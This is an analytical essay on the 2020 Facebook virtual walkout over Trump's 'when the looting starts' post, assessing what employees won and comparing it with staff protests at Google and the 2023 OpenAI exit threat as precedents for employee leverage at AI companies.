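# The 2020 Facebook Walkout as a Precedent for Employee Influence at AI Companies

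## The Trump post, Facebook's decision and the walkout of 1 June 2020

On 1 June 2020, employees of Facebook, now Meta, stopped work for a day to protest a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive. He had left up a post in which President Donald Trump wrote of protests in Minneapolis that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Most staff were working from home because of the coronavirus pandemic, so the walkout was virtual. The protesters took the day off and said so in automatic email replies and public posts, but Zuckerberg kept Trump's post up.

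Staff at Google, OpenAI and other AI developers have also tried to overturn decisions that their leaders wanted to keep, and the Facebook case is an early, well-documented one to compare with theirs. It is a test of employee leverage, the ability of staff to change a company decision by harming the company or threatening to. The test was hard because Zuckerberg controlled the shareholder vote and had defended his decision in public before anyone stopped work.

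### The post and the rule against inciting violence

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, a Black resident of the city, and protests soon spread from there across the United States. On 28 May Trump posted the same message on Facebook and Twitter. He wrote of "THUGS", said the military stood behind the governor of Minnesota, and warned that "we will assume control" if there was any difficulty. The line about looting and shooting came next. It dates to 1967, when Walter Headley, then Miami's police chief, used the phrase to explain how he dealt with unrest in Black parts of the city, according to BuzzFeed News' *Despite Calling Trump's Post On Minneapolis "Divisive And Inflammatory"*.

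Twitter put the message behind a warning that it broke the company's rule against glorifying violence. Users could still click through and read it, but they could no longer like or retweet it. Facebook took no action on the identical post. On 29 May, about 16 hours after Twitter acted, Zuckerberg explained the decision. He wrote that he personally found the post divisive and inflammatory, but that the company had read it as "a warning about state action" because it referred to the National Guard. He believed people needed to know if the government was planning to use force, Fortune (2020) reported that day.

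The rule in question was Facebook's standard on violence and incitement, which is described in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020), a two-year review by outside lawyers and advocates with the company's cooperation. The standard barred threats that could lead to death, including calls for severe violence, statements of intent, and "aspirational or conditional statements to commit high-severity violence". Trump's sentence looks much like a conditional statement of that sort, but the state-action exception protected it. Facebook read its violence rules as allowing warnings that the state would use force, even lethal force against people accused of crimes. The company told the auditors that this exception was much older than Trump's post.

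Zuckerberg explained the reasoning to staff at a meeting a few days later. Recode's *Read the transcript of Mark Zuckerberg's tense meeting with Facebook employees* (2020) reproduces the discussion from a leaked recording. His policy team had given him three possible readings of the post. The team thought it most likely that the post discussed the use of force by the state, which the rules allowed. The post might instead predict violence without encouraging it, which the rules also allowed, or it might incite violence, in which case Facebook would have to remove it. A warning label was not an option, because Facebook did not label incitement. Zuckerberg also did not rely on the newsworthiness exemption, under which Facebook left up some rule-breaking posts because the public had an interest in seeing them. He said the exemption did not cover incitement, whoever the author was.

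The auditors thought the exception did not cover Trump's post. They pointed out that police may not shoot people for stealing, so a threat to do so is not a warning of lawful state action, and that a threat from someone in power may encourage private citizens to take up arms. One of Zuckerberg's own precedents also weakens his case. Facebook had removed a post by a Hong Kong legislator who wanted the police to clear out and kill protesters, which also concerned state force. He could answer that the legislator called for violence while Trump warned of it, but it is hard to tell a warning from a call when the speaker is a president who commands the military.

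Facebook's classifier for violence and incitement had also rated the post almost 90% likely to break the rule. The figure comes from an internal analysis of 5 June 2020, which the former employee Frances Haugen later disclosed and the Los Angeles Times' *America 'on fire'* (2021) describes. A company spokesperson replied that such predictions are sometimes wrong and that human review, which this post received, is more accurate. That is a reasonable answer about the software, but it does not address the auditors' objection to the human reviewers' judgement.

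### Who decided

Policy staff on the US East Coast and in London wrote the first analysis, and Zuckerberg had it when he woke on 29 May. He spent the day consulting a group of eight or nine people. The Washington Post's *Facebook employees said they were 'caught in an abusive relationship' with Trump* lists the chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, the policy executives Joel Kaplan and Nick Clegg, the diversity chief Maxine Williams, the head of human resources and the general counsel. Williams was the only Black person in the group. An employee later asked whether the vice-president for integrity, whose teams worked on voter suppression and violence, had taken part. Zuckerberg first said yes, then said he was not sure. Murphy and Cacace urged Facebook to remove the post, but they did not reach the decision-makers until after the decision.

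On the same day, Facebook's policy team called the White House in the morning to express concern about the post, and Trump later telephoned Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg told staff that he had more or less decided by the time Trump called. Many employees learned of the call from the press on Sunday 31 May, which made them angrier.

Nobody in the group could overrule Zuckerberg, and neither could the shareholders. Facebook had two classes of stock, with one vote and ten votes per share, and he owned most of the ten-vote shares. Facebook's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2020) puts his share of the votes at 53.1% on 31 March 2020, or 57.9% including the shares he voted by proxy for Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder. This gave him voting control, meaning enough votes to decide company matters alone. The agenda for the annual meeting on 27 May, the day before Trump's post, included shareholder proposals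 on political advertising and on adding a civil rights expert to the board. The board opposed both, and Zuckerberg's votes were enough to defeat them. Employees who wanted a different decision therefore had to persuade him, or make the existing one damaging enough that he would reverse it.

### How the protest worked

Staff first objected through internal channels. Some reported Trump's post for moderators to review, and others argued on Workplace, the internal message board. On Saturday 30 May a group of Black executives met Zuckerberg and Sandberg to object. That weekend employees also started to criticise the decision on Twitter under their own names, which few had done before. The Washington Post notes that Facebook staff typically signed non-disclosure agreements, and a former employee, Mark Luckie, told BuzzFeed News for *Tweets, Dissent, And A Virtual Walkout* that the critics were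 risking future jobs as well as their current ones.

*Facebook workers slam Mark Zuckerberg over Trump's inflammatory posts* (Abril, 2020) collected comments from 13 of these employees. Ten worked in design, and several held senior posts, such as director of product design or head of design for a device. They were not a cross-section of the company, but management could not easily dismiss them as junior.

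On Monday 1 June the participants logged in to Facebook's systems, requested time off to support the protesters across the country, and set an automatic reply saying they were out of the office in protest. Frenkel, Isaac and Kang (2020), in *Facebook Employees Stage Virtual Walkout to Protest Trump Posts*, add that staff were circulating petitions and threatening to resign. Google's staff had walked out of their offices in front of cameras in 2018, but Facebook's were working from home, so the stoppage was visible mainly through the tweets.

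Two software engineers announced the next day that they were resigning. Timothy Aveni wrote that Facebook had failed to hold Trump to the standards it applied to everyone else. Owen Anderson said that he could no longer support policies he disagreed with, but also that his departure had been "in the works for a while", as Fortune reported. The Washington Post counted three departures and called all three employees "high-ranking", which does not fit Aveni, whom the same article identifies as a software engineer. The employees resigned individually. An exit threat, in which staff jointly threaten to resign unless the company meets a demand, would have put a different kind of pressure on Zuckerberg.

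### How many people took part

Press reports of the walkout's size differ by a factor of perhaps ten. Frenkel and colleagues wrote of "dozens" on the day itself, while employees were still organising. Newton's *Nine things we learned from leaked audio of Mark Zuckerberg*, published in The Verge a day later, put it at "a few hundred", and Axios' *Facebook's first major public worker walkout* gave "reportedly hundreds". Abril called the number unknown, probably the most accurate description. A request for time off to support the protesters does not show whether the employee objected to Zuckerberg's decision or wanted to join a march against police violence, and many no doubt meant both.

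The Washington Post reported that Facebook had about 45,000 full-time employees, while Meta (2020) reported a headcount of 48,268 at the end of March. By either figure, a few hundred people were about 1% of staff or less.

The coverage also reports that 5,500 employees, many more than were counted in the walkout, backed one question for the staff meeting of 2 June. Employees submitted and voted on questions for this weekly meeting, and Zuckerberg answered the ten or so with the most votes, as The Verge's *Facebook leaks show Mark Zuckerberg defending his decisions to angry employees* explains. The winning question began "Can we please change our policies around political free speech?" and went on to say that politicians should not be exempt from fact-checking or from the removal of hate speech. Because the question stated a position, a vote for it is decent evidence of agreement, and 5,500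 votes means roughly one employee in nine. But the question concerned politicians in general, and voting took a moment and carried little risk, whereas joining the walkout meant withholding a day's work. The vote shows how many more employees were sympathetic, but not how many of them would have stopped work if asked.

### What they asked for and what it cost

The participants had no agreed platform. On Monday morning, with the stoppage under way, many employees were still discussing a list of demands for management. Their public statements and the questions they put to Zuckerberg contain four:

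- Remove the post or label it. Brandon Dail, an engineer, wanted Trump's "glorification of violence" flagged or taken down. Sara Zhang, a designer, complained that the policy left only two choices, keeping a post up or removing it, and her colleague Ryan Freitas wrote that there were dozens of others, because Facebook's designers had built them.
- End the special treatment of politicians. This was the subject of the question with 5,500 votes, and Aveni gave it as his reason for leaving.
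- Open up the decision process. Trevor Phillippi, who designed Facebook's Messenger, asked the company to revisit the decision and be more open about how it had made it. Others wanted to know exactly which executives had been in the room.
- Include Black leaders in such decisions. Phillippi asked for this as well. Black people made up 4% of Facebook's employees and 3% of its senior leadership.

Only the first demand required Zuckerberg to reverse his decision. He could meet the other three, in whole or in part, while leaving the post up.

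Facebook did not punish employees for taking part or require them to use paid leave for the day. A spokesperson said that the company encouraged employees "to speak openly when they disagree with leadership". This response was both generous and shrewd, because a stoppage puts pressure on an employer partly when participants visibly give something up, and these employees gave up neither pay nor holiday. The company lost one day's work from about 1% of its staff.

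The larger harm was to Facebook's reputation. Talkspace, an online therapy company, broke off talks on a partnership worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its chief executive said he hoped other firms would follow the employees' lead. The money was trivial for a company with a market value above $660 billion, but Zuckerberg told staff that the decision had probably carried "a massive practical cost". He was referring to the decision, not the walkout, and people outside the company would have been angry even if employees had not walked out.

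### The staff meeting of 2 June

Zuckerberg brought the weekly meeting forward from Thursday to Tuesday, and 25,000 employees joined by video. *Facebook's Zuckerberg defends his handling of Trump post to staff* (Wagner and Frier, 2020) reported that he would not change his mind.

Zuckerberg defended the decision by saying he had a duty to apply the rules as they stood. He had looked for the best argument that the post was incitement but "couldn't get there". In his view, the phrase about looting referred to aggressive and perhaps excessive policing, but had "no history of being read as a dog whistle" for vigilantes. He was unwilling to rewrite the policy in a single day during unrest, because it applied in countries with very different histories and a hurried change could do more harm than good. He also worried that speech rules only ever tighten, because each new restriction looks sensible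 when people are angry about a particular post, and nobody campaigns to lift the old ones. He reminded staff that people had seen the video of Floyd's murder because someone could post it on Facebook.

One employee asked whether the exception would protect a police chief who used Facebook to send squads into Black neighbourhoods to shoot people, or a Turkish president who ordered his forces to shoot Kurds. The same employee argued that state violence against a vulnerable group always draws in vigilantes, which challenged Zuckerberg's claim about the phrase. Zuckerberg had no worked-out reply, but he called the questions good and said the policy on state force needed another look. It was one of seven points he promised to review. Another employee asked why so many clever people were twisting the rules to avoid antagonising Trump. Afterwards an employee told Newton that "no one thinks he gave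 a single real answer".

Not everyone on the call was hostile. One speaker thanked Zuckerberg and asked how employees could show their support for him without seeming insensitive to their colleagues. Another employee told Newton that most of the company supported the decision but that people were afraid to say so. The day before, Jason Toff, a director of product management, had written on Twitter that most of the coworkers he had spoken to shared his objections. Both were generalising from private conversations, and the 5,500 votes don't show who was right, because the other eight-ninths of the staff may have agreed with Zuckerberg, disagreed quietly or not looked at the poll. If most employees did support the decision, Zuckerberg had little reason to expect a bigger stoppage, though one employee who watched him on the call thought he looked "really scared".

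## What the walkout won and what it failed to win

On Friday 5 June, four days after the walkout, Zuckerberg set out the seven reviews he had promised at the staff meeting in a letter to employees. He published it the same day, and MediaVillage reprinted it as *Facebook Comment from Mark Zuckerberg*. He acknowledged that his decision had left many of them "angry, disappointed, and hurt", but he did not withdraw it. He listed seven areas of work:

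1. the rules that allowed threats of state force, especially where police use excessive force or a country is in a state of unrest
2. the rules on voter suppression, given that the election would take place during a pandemic
3. alternatives to either leaving a post up or taking it down, such as labels
4. a clearer and more transparent process for making decisions
5. whether the right groups and voices take part in those decisions
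6. new products to advance racial justice
7. a "voter hub" with reliable information about registering and voting

Zuckerberg warned in his letter that he might not want to make changes in all of the policy areas under review. He was already doubtful about labels, which he thought could lead Facebook to editorialise about posts that broke no rule. Reuters called the letter "a partial concession to critics" (*Zuckerberg to review policies after facing backlash*, The Express Tribune, 2020).

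The only firm commitments were the racial justice products and the voter hub, and neither was among the protesters' four demands. The reviews of state force and labelling addressed the demand to remove or label the post, and the reviews of transparency and representation addressed two other demands. None of the seven items addressed politicians' exemption from fact-checking, although the question with 5,500 votes had been about that exemption.

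### Would the new label have covered the post?

Zuckerberg announced the first new policies on 26 June, in a post reprinted as *Our policies ahead of the 2020 elections*. Facebook would soon label some of the posts it left up under the newsworthiness exemption and warn users who shared them. MPR News' *In reversal, Facebook to label politicians' rule-breaking posts as ad boycott grows* said that this made it possible for Facebook to label Trump's posts, much as Twitter did.

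Facebook's label for newsworthy posts that broke its rules did not apply to the post that employees had walked out over, because Facebook had decided that the post did not break them. Zuckerberg repeated on 26 June that incitement could not count as newsworthy, so if Facebook had reclassified the post as incitement, it would have had to remove it. The designers who had asked for an option between removal and inaction therefore did not get one for posts of this kind.

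The label would also be rare. Facebook told Murphy and Cacace that in the previous year it had applied the exemption to politicians' posts only 15 times worldwide, and once in the United States.

The new voting links had a much wider reach. Facebook would add a link to its promised Voting Information Center on posts that discussed voting, including those by politicians. In May Trump had written that mail-in ballots would be "substantially fraudulent", and Facebook had left that post alone too. A spokeswoman confirmed that the post would have carried a link under the new policy, according to a Reuters report on NDTV.

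This was a real but mild change in how Facebook treated a president's posts. The link did not indicate whether a post was true, and Facebook added the same one to accurate posts about voting. Ethan Zuckerman, who directed the Center for Civic Media at MIT, predicted that people would start ignoring links that appeared everywhere (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook to label all rule-breaking posts, including Trump's*). The auditors shared that worry and wanted Facebook to remove false claims that official ballots were illegal.

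Under the rest of the package, Facebook would remove false claims about conditions at polling places in the 72 hours before the election, as well as false claims that immigration agents were checking papers there. It also banned ads claiming that people of a particular race, religion, immigration status or similar group threatened the safety, health or survival of others.

### The state-action exception

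The audit came out on 8 July. Murphy and Cacace reported that Facebook had not reversed its decision on the post, and that they could not tell whether the review of the state-action exception would change anything.

They also had new evidence about the risk of vigilantes, which Zuckerberg had played down at the staff meeting. After Facebook left the post up, more than five political and merchandise ads ran on the platform with the message that armed citizens could or should shoot looters or "ANTIFA terrorists". People saw the ads more than 200,000 times before Facebook removed them. The ads show that some Americans were applying the same idea to private citizens within weeks, although this does not prove that the post inspired the ads.

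The review did eventually produce something. Meta (2021), in a progress report on the audit published that November, describes a new framework for posts about state force by senior officials. It weighs the risk of harm offline against the importance of the public knowing about the statement. Staff consider:

- whether the official can use force or order it
- whether the force would be legal
- who the target is
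- whether the place is in a state of civil unrest
- how severe the force would be
- whether the people targeted have enough notice of it from other sources

Meta marked the recommendation to revisit the exception as "Implemented".

Trump's post would have fared badly on most of these factors. He commanded the military, the threatened force was lethal, there was unrest in Minneapolis, and the auditors had explained why police may not shoot people for looting. The last factor on Meta's list also weakens Zuckerberg's argument that people needed to know about the government's plans, because Trump had published the same words on Twitter and the press had reported them widely. But Meta did not say how the factors combine or how they would have applied to this post, so staff using the framework could reach a different decision but would not have to.

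Meta also adopted a rule against coded threats after consulting more than 50 outside experts. One signal reviewers look for is a reference to a historical incident of violence, which arguably fits Trump's phrase. Facebook's *Violence & Incitement Carve-outs*, a set of slides from November 2020, proposed narrowing a related exception that let users post some threats against people accused of crimes, because of the danger of vigilante violence.

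The state-action framework is probably the closest the protesters came to winning their argument. It covers both situations Zuckerberg had promised to look at, excessive force and civil unrest. But Meta announced it about 17 months after the walkout, when Trump was out of office and suspended from Facebook, and did not apply it to the original post.

### The other three demands

The demand to end politicians' special treatment made little progress in 2020. Zuckerberg said the policies of 26 June had no exceptions for politicians, but the older exceptions remained. Murphy and Cacace found that Facebook still exempted politicians from fact-checking. Facebook could also leave up a politician's call to keep a racial or religious group out of politics if it judged the post newsworthy. In November 2021, Meta was still considering whether to remove that exception.

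A larger change came in June 2021, when Facebook stopped presuming that whatever politicians say is newsworthy. In *Facebook puts the final nail in Mark Zuckerberg's free speech master plan*, Abril (2021) wrote that the company had almost entirely reversed its position on free speech after a flood of hate and false claims about COVID-19 and election fraud. Those events explain the change better than the walkout a year earlier.

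Zuckerberg had offered to be more open about the briefings he received. In November 2020 a spokesman described a companywide framework called "Better Decisions", but it covered product decisions, and its stated aims were accuracy and a good user experience. A year later Meta still listed a process for escalating content decisions with civil rights implications as "In Progress or Ongoing".

The demand to include Black leaders in decisions fared best. Facebook had the chief diversity officer report directly to Sandberg and take an active part in key executive meetings. It also promised to have 30% more Black people in leadership positions within five years, and to hire a vice-president for civil rights who could raise objections before it launched a policy. Roy Austin took that job in early 2021 and led a team of nine. However, civil rights groups had been asking for a permanent structure of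 this kind since 2019, so the protest at most sped up its creation.

### Who deserves the credit

Employees' strongest claim to credit is for the policy review. Zuckerberg announced it to them the day after the walkout and put it in writing three days later. He wrote that it drew on feedback from employees, civil rights experts and internal specialists. The review also took up complaints employees had made that week about labels and who was involved in decisions. AFP wrote in *Zuckerberg promises Facebook policy review* (Dawn, 2020) that the letter "appeared aimed at quelling anger inside the company". The advertiser boycott had not yet begun, so it cannot have been the cause.

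People outside the company were also pressing Zuckerberg that week. Rashad Robinson, president of the civil rights group Color of Change, argued with him directly within days of the post. Former employees published a letter of protest, and members of a House committee demanded an explanation. Murphy and Cacace attribute the "positive movement" of June to the uproar as a whole, without ranking its sources. The effects of each source can't be separated by date either, because everyone was reacting to the same decision at the same time.

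The auditors and civil rights groups have a much stronger claim to credit for the policies of 26 June. Zuckerberg wrote that many of the changes came "directly from feedback from the civil rights community" and reflected months of work with the auditors. Facebook's *Meeting the Unique Challenges of the 2020 Elections* (2020) calls much of the package "a direct result of our civil rights audit". The company had a reason to prefer this account, since taking expert advice looks better than giving in to pressure, but the content of the package supports it. Civil rights groups had been telling Facebook since July 2019 that voter suppression was their biggest concern, and most of the new rules were about voting.

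The rival explanation is financial pressure from advertisers. In June civil rights groups, including the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP and Color of Change, launched Stop Hate for Profit, a campaign asking companies not to advertise on Facebook in July. More than 90 had joined by 26 June. That day Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, said it would stop advertising on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in the United States for the rest of the year. Facebook's shares closed 8.3% lower, a loss of more than $50 billion in market value.

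MPR News reported that Unilever made its announcement shortly before Zuckerberg spoke. That was too late to have shaped a package of detailed rules on voting and ads, although it may have affected how he presented them. The wider boycott is harder to rule out as an influence. It had been growing for more than a week, and Hershey said it had complained to Facebook about hate speech earlier in June. The package also included a ban on hateful ads, the part advertisers were most likely to care about. Zuckerberg did not mention the boycott in his speech, but he was unlikely to acknowledge it publicly even if it had influenced him.

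The share price is poor evidence of what investors thought of Facebook's rules, because Twitter had labelled Trump's post and its shares still fell by 7.3% on the same day. But the fall is relevant to employee leverage, because Facebook lost far more value that Friday than a one-day stoppage by about 1% of its staff could cost it. Zuckerberg had enough shareholder votes to withstand the fall, and he did not reverse his decision on the post.

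The boycott's organisers were unimpressed by what they got. Robinson called the speech "11 minutes of wasted opportunity", and leading civil rights groups complained of "incremental steps" in the NAACP's *Facebook's Latest Policy on Hate Speech and Voter Disinformation Misses the Mark* (2020).

### What Facebook's own analysis found

The internal memo that put the chance of a violation at almost 90% dates from the same day as Zuckerberg's letter. According to the Los Angeles Times, the employee who wrote it also found that reports of violence on Facebook had risen fivefold in the days after the post, complaints of hate speech had tripled and reports of false news had doubled. Before 28 May, the reports of hate and violence had come mostly from the Minneapolis area. The employee concluded that by 2 June "the entire country was basically 'on fire'".

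Facebook replied that the increase came from "a critical moment in history for the racial justice movement", and that nobody could separate the effect of the post from that of Floyd's murder. The objection is fair, because protests spread across the country in the same few days and would have produced more reports of violence and hate speech whatever Trump wrote. The comments on reshared copies of his message, some of which called for people to "start shooting these thugs", are stronger evidence because they responded directly to the post.

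Employees suggested limiting reshares of similar posts in future, a milder step than removal. The public did not learn of the analysis until Haugen's disclosures in 2021. The people who walked out on 1 June had to argue from the post's words and their history, and the civil rights leaders who met Zuckerberg that month did not have the figures either. If the analysis had been public in June 2020, Zuckerberg would have found it harder to maintain that the post clearly broke no rule.

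### Brandon Dail's dismissal and limits on internal debate

Facebook had promised not to punish people for walking out, and it seems to have kept its word. The possible exception is Brandon Dail, an engineer who had wanted Trump's post flagged or taken down. On 12 June he announced that Facebook had fired him. The reason was a 2 June tweet criticising a colleague for declining to add a statement of support for Black Lives Matter to a software project's documentation. "Intentionally not making a statement is already political," Dail wrote, according to Fox Business' *Facebook employee who protested inaction on Trump posts says he was fired*.

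Facebook confirmed that it dismissed Dail for singling out a colleague in public, according to a CNN report on WSVN, and Dail said he was not claiming that the dismissal was unjust. He had also criticised the company again that week for leaving up Trump's conspiracy theory about an injured protester in Buffalo. The timing looks bad, but six other engineers on his team had joined the protest and there is no report that Facebook fired them. On this evidence, his dismissal was punishment for what he did to his colleague, not retaliation for the walkout. It may still have made other employees more careful about what they tweeted.

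Facebook also made internal protest less visible. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a Workplace group called "Take Action", which employees formed to show their anger over the post. It grew to more than 1,500 members, compared with the few hundred in most counts of the walkout. Members changed their profile photos to a raised fist. In September the company told staff to keep contentious political debates to designated spaces. It also required profile photos to show the employee's real face or first initial, which ruled out the fist. Some workers saw this as a crackdown.

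By November only about half of employees believed Facebook had a positive effect on the world, down from roughly three-quarters earlier in the year. Fewer also said they intended to stay. This discontent could have given employees leverage if they had left in large numbers or threatened to leave together, but those who quit mostly did so on their own.

Employees had more success through their ordinary work. Days after the November election, a team showed Zuckerberg that false claims about the vote were spreading fast, and he agreed to make reliable news sources more prominent. The team had data and a plan Facebook had already prepared, and it was not asking him to reverse a public decision. But the company kept the change only temporarily, although staff asked whether it could stay.

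### How long the changes lasted

The voter hub opened in August 2020, and Meta estimated that more than 33 million people visited it on Election Day. By November 2021, some of the election measures were no longer active.

Facebook suspended Trump's account after his supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, a step it had declined to take over any of his posts in 2020. The Oversight Board, which Facebook had set up to review its content decisions independently, told the company to decide within six months on a penalty consistent with its rules for other users. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. Meta restored the account in February 2023 but threatened heavier penalties if he broke the rules again. It dropped those special penalties in July 2024.

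The promise that incitement would never count as newsworthy lasted less than three years. In 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech on Facebook. Meta's *Video of a Speech from the Cambodian Prime Minister* acknowledges that the company found the speech broke its rule on violence and incitement but left it up as newsworthy. The Oversight Board overturned that decision and recommended that Meta explicitly exclude incitement from the newsworthiness exemption. Meta replied that it was assessing whether this was feasible, according to Engadget's *Meta declines Oversight Board recommendation to suspend Cambodia's former Prime Minister*.

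In January 2025, shortly before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely on notes written by users. Politicians' exemption no longer mattered there because fact-checkers would not check anyone's posts, an outcome the 5,500 employees are unlikely to have wanted. Meta also relaxed its hate speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender, and within days it ended its diversity programmes for hiring and suppliers.

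The rules on violence have proved more durable. In June 2026, Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy still banned coded threats. But Meta had revised the policy that spring, and The Intercept (2026) reported that the company could now suppress comments or ban users for mentioning "antifa" alongside other signs of a threat.

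## Stopping work and threatening to resign at Google and OpenAI

Google employees protested against several company decisions in 2018, two years before the Facebook walkout. They won part of what they wanted in both their campaign against a military drone contract and their campaign over sexual harassment. When a smaller group occupied Google offices over another contract in 2024, the company fired them. Employees won most completely at OpenAI in November 2023, when almost the whole staff threatened to leave and got their chief executive back within days.

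### How withheld labour puts pressure on a company

A stoppage does an employer little harm at first, because staff can catch up on a missed day. The harm grows as deadlines slip, customers complain and people start to accept jobs elsewhere. An employer gives in when it expects holding out to do more harm than conceding. A threat to resign can therefore work before anyone has left, if managers believe it.

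Five questions help to estimate how much pressure a protest creates:

1. **How many people join?** Managers can cover for a few absent employees, or dismiss them, but not for most of a department.
2. **How hard are they to replace?** Nine people can matter more than a thousand if nobody else can do their job.
3. **How long do they stay out?** An employer can wait out a stoppage with a known end.
4. **Do they have somewhere else to go?** People with another job waiting risk less, and their threat to leave is more believable.
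5. **Can anyone outvote the decision-maker?** If a board or the shareholders can overrule an executive, staff can try to win them over instead.

How much power workers need also depends on how much their demand would cost the employer. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) takes this point from the labour organiser Jane McAlevey, who says that "high concession costs require high power". In her examples, a vocal minority of janitors could win because their demands were cheap to meet, while nurses who want more staff on each ward may have to strike.

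By these measures the Facebook walkout was weak: about 1% of staff stopped for one day without losing pay, and Zuckerberg had voting control.

### Project Maven, 2018

Google's work on image recognition for military drones under Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, became public in March 2018. In April, employees wrote a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, gives 3,000 signatures, while Boag and colleagues give 4,000. The figures probably differ because people kept signing after the first press reports. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so even the higher figure is just under 5% of its workforce.

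Some employees went beyond the letter and withheld their work. About a dozen resigned. Nine software engineers refused to build an "air gap", a physical separation between machines holding government data and all other machines. Google needed it to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for secure government contracts. According to Boag and colleagues, these engineers were influential, and the company did not want to alienate or bypass them.

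In June Google announced it would not renew the contract, which ran out the following year. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles, and that it lacked some of the required certifications. The missing air gap may partly explain why it lacked them.

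Google's staff could not outvote the leadership either, because the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held a majority of Alphabet's votes. But meeting the staff's demand would cost Google little. Maven was worth $9 million to a company with annual revenue above $100 billion, although many people saw it as a trial run for JEDI. The few engineers who refused the work were hard to replace, and they set no end date for their refusal. The people who resigned lost the most, and there are no reports that Google punished anyone for signing the letter.

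Maven is the best example of employees reversing a decision that leaders had defended, but the result did not last. Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025.

### The Google walkout of November 2018

On 1 November, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out of Google's offices around the world to protest sexual harassment. The New York Times had revealed that Andy Rubin, the creator of Android, left Google with a $90 million payout after an allegation of sexual misconduct (MIT Technology Review, *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers*, 2022). Rubin denied the allegation.

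They had five demands:

- an end to forced arbitration, which made staff take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of a court
- equal pay and opportunity
- a public report on sexual harassment at the company
- a better way to report misconduct
- an employee representative on the board, and a chief diversity officer who answered directly to the chief executive

Google's turnout was far larger than Facebook's, but its share of the workforce is harder to estimate. Alphabet had about 94,000 employees at the time, and according to the magazine Logic, more than half of Google's workforce were contract or temporary workers. The 20,000 who walked out were therefore probably about a tenth of everyone who worked there.

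Within a week of the walkout, Google ended forced arbitration for claims of sexual harassment and assault, and in early 2019 it extended the change to all employee disputes. Belfield says the walkout "contributed to" this result for full-time workers. Contractors had marched too, but the change did not cover those employed by outside firms. Employees also did not get a seat on the board.

The protest's main strength was its size. Nobody stayed out longer than a day, and the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told staff beforehand that they would have the support they needed to take part. Forced arbitration was also fairly easy to give up. Microsoft and Uber had already dropped it for harassment claims, and Google's leaders were not publicly defending their handling of the Rubin case. The walkout is therefore good evidence that a large protest can speed up a concession, but weaker evidence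 that it can overturn a decision leaders are determined to keep.

Most people who joined the 2018 Google walkout were not punished, but two of the organisers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, said the following spring that managers had retaliated against them. Google denied it, and both women left the company in 2019. That November, Google fired several employees who had campaigned against its work with US Customs and Border Protection. The acting head of the National Labor Relations Board later said that Google had "arguably violated" labour law in three of these cases, according to OnLabor, a blog on labour law.

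### The Nimbus sit-ins of 2024

Project Nimbus is a contract worth about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024, Google employees who wanted the company to cancel the contract occupied parts of its offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, including the office of Thomas Kurian, head of Google Cloud. They stayed for most of the working day, until police arrested nine of them.

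Google fired 28 people the next day and more the following week. The organisers put the total at about 50 and said some of those fired had not taken part. Google, which kept the contract, said it had confirmed that everyone it fired was involved in disruptive activity.

The protesters had little leverage. A few dozen people out of about 180,000 took part, and Google evidently thought it could do without them. The company had cut about 12,000 jobs the year before, so other employees had reason to fear for their own. Conceding would also have been expensive. Abdalla (2025) notes in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that technology companies have started to sign contracts with clauses that prevent cancellation under pressure from workers. Israel's finance ministry said in 2021 that the Nimbus terms did not allow the suppliers to stop the service because of a boycott.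 Employees who oppose a contract with such a clause are asking their company to break it, whereas the Maven protesters only needed Google not to renew a contract.

The comparison with Maven does not show how much any one of these differences mattered. Occupying an executive's office is more disruptive than signing a letter, and Google might have fired people for it in 2018 too.

### The OpenAI exit threat of November 2023

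On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The non-profit board controlled the company, so investors and staff had no vote. Four of the six directors made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day.

On 20 November, OpenAI employees published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and Brockman and then stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed it. Microsoft had already hired the two men to lead a new research group and had promised jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

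The employees were in a very strong position. Over 90% of the staff had signed the letter, including most of the people who knew how to build and run the company's models. They were threatening to leave for good and had jobs to go to. Nobody could outvote the directors, but if the directors had held out, they would have controlled a company with almost no employees. Late on 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board, while Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman accepted an outside investigation and did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

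The signatories lost nothing by threatening to resign, because they never had to do it. It is unknown how many would really have moved to Microsoft, and signing was easier once most colleagues had signed. Investors and Microsoft were also pressing for Altman's return, so the staff were not solely responsible for it, but the directors could have resisted investors for much longer if employees had been willing to stay.

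The case shows that employees had great leverage, but it is weak evidence that staff can restrain a company on safety grounds. They used their leverage to restore Altman as chief executive after the directors responsible for OpenAI's mission had removed him. They also had money at stake, because his dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of employee shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. If staff wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model, the chief executive would be against them, a rival might have no reason to offer all of them jobs, and success could reduce the value of their own shares.

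There is a reasonable case that the staff were instead defending the mission. The directors had given them almost no explanation for dismissing Altman. According to the letter, the directors had also told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Employees who believed that OpenAI was more careful than its competitors had good reason to prevent its destruction. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and Jan Leike, who led research on controlling advanced AI with Sutskever. The outside investigation later concluded that the dismissal had not been about product safety or the pace of development.

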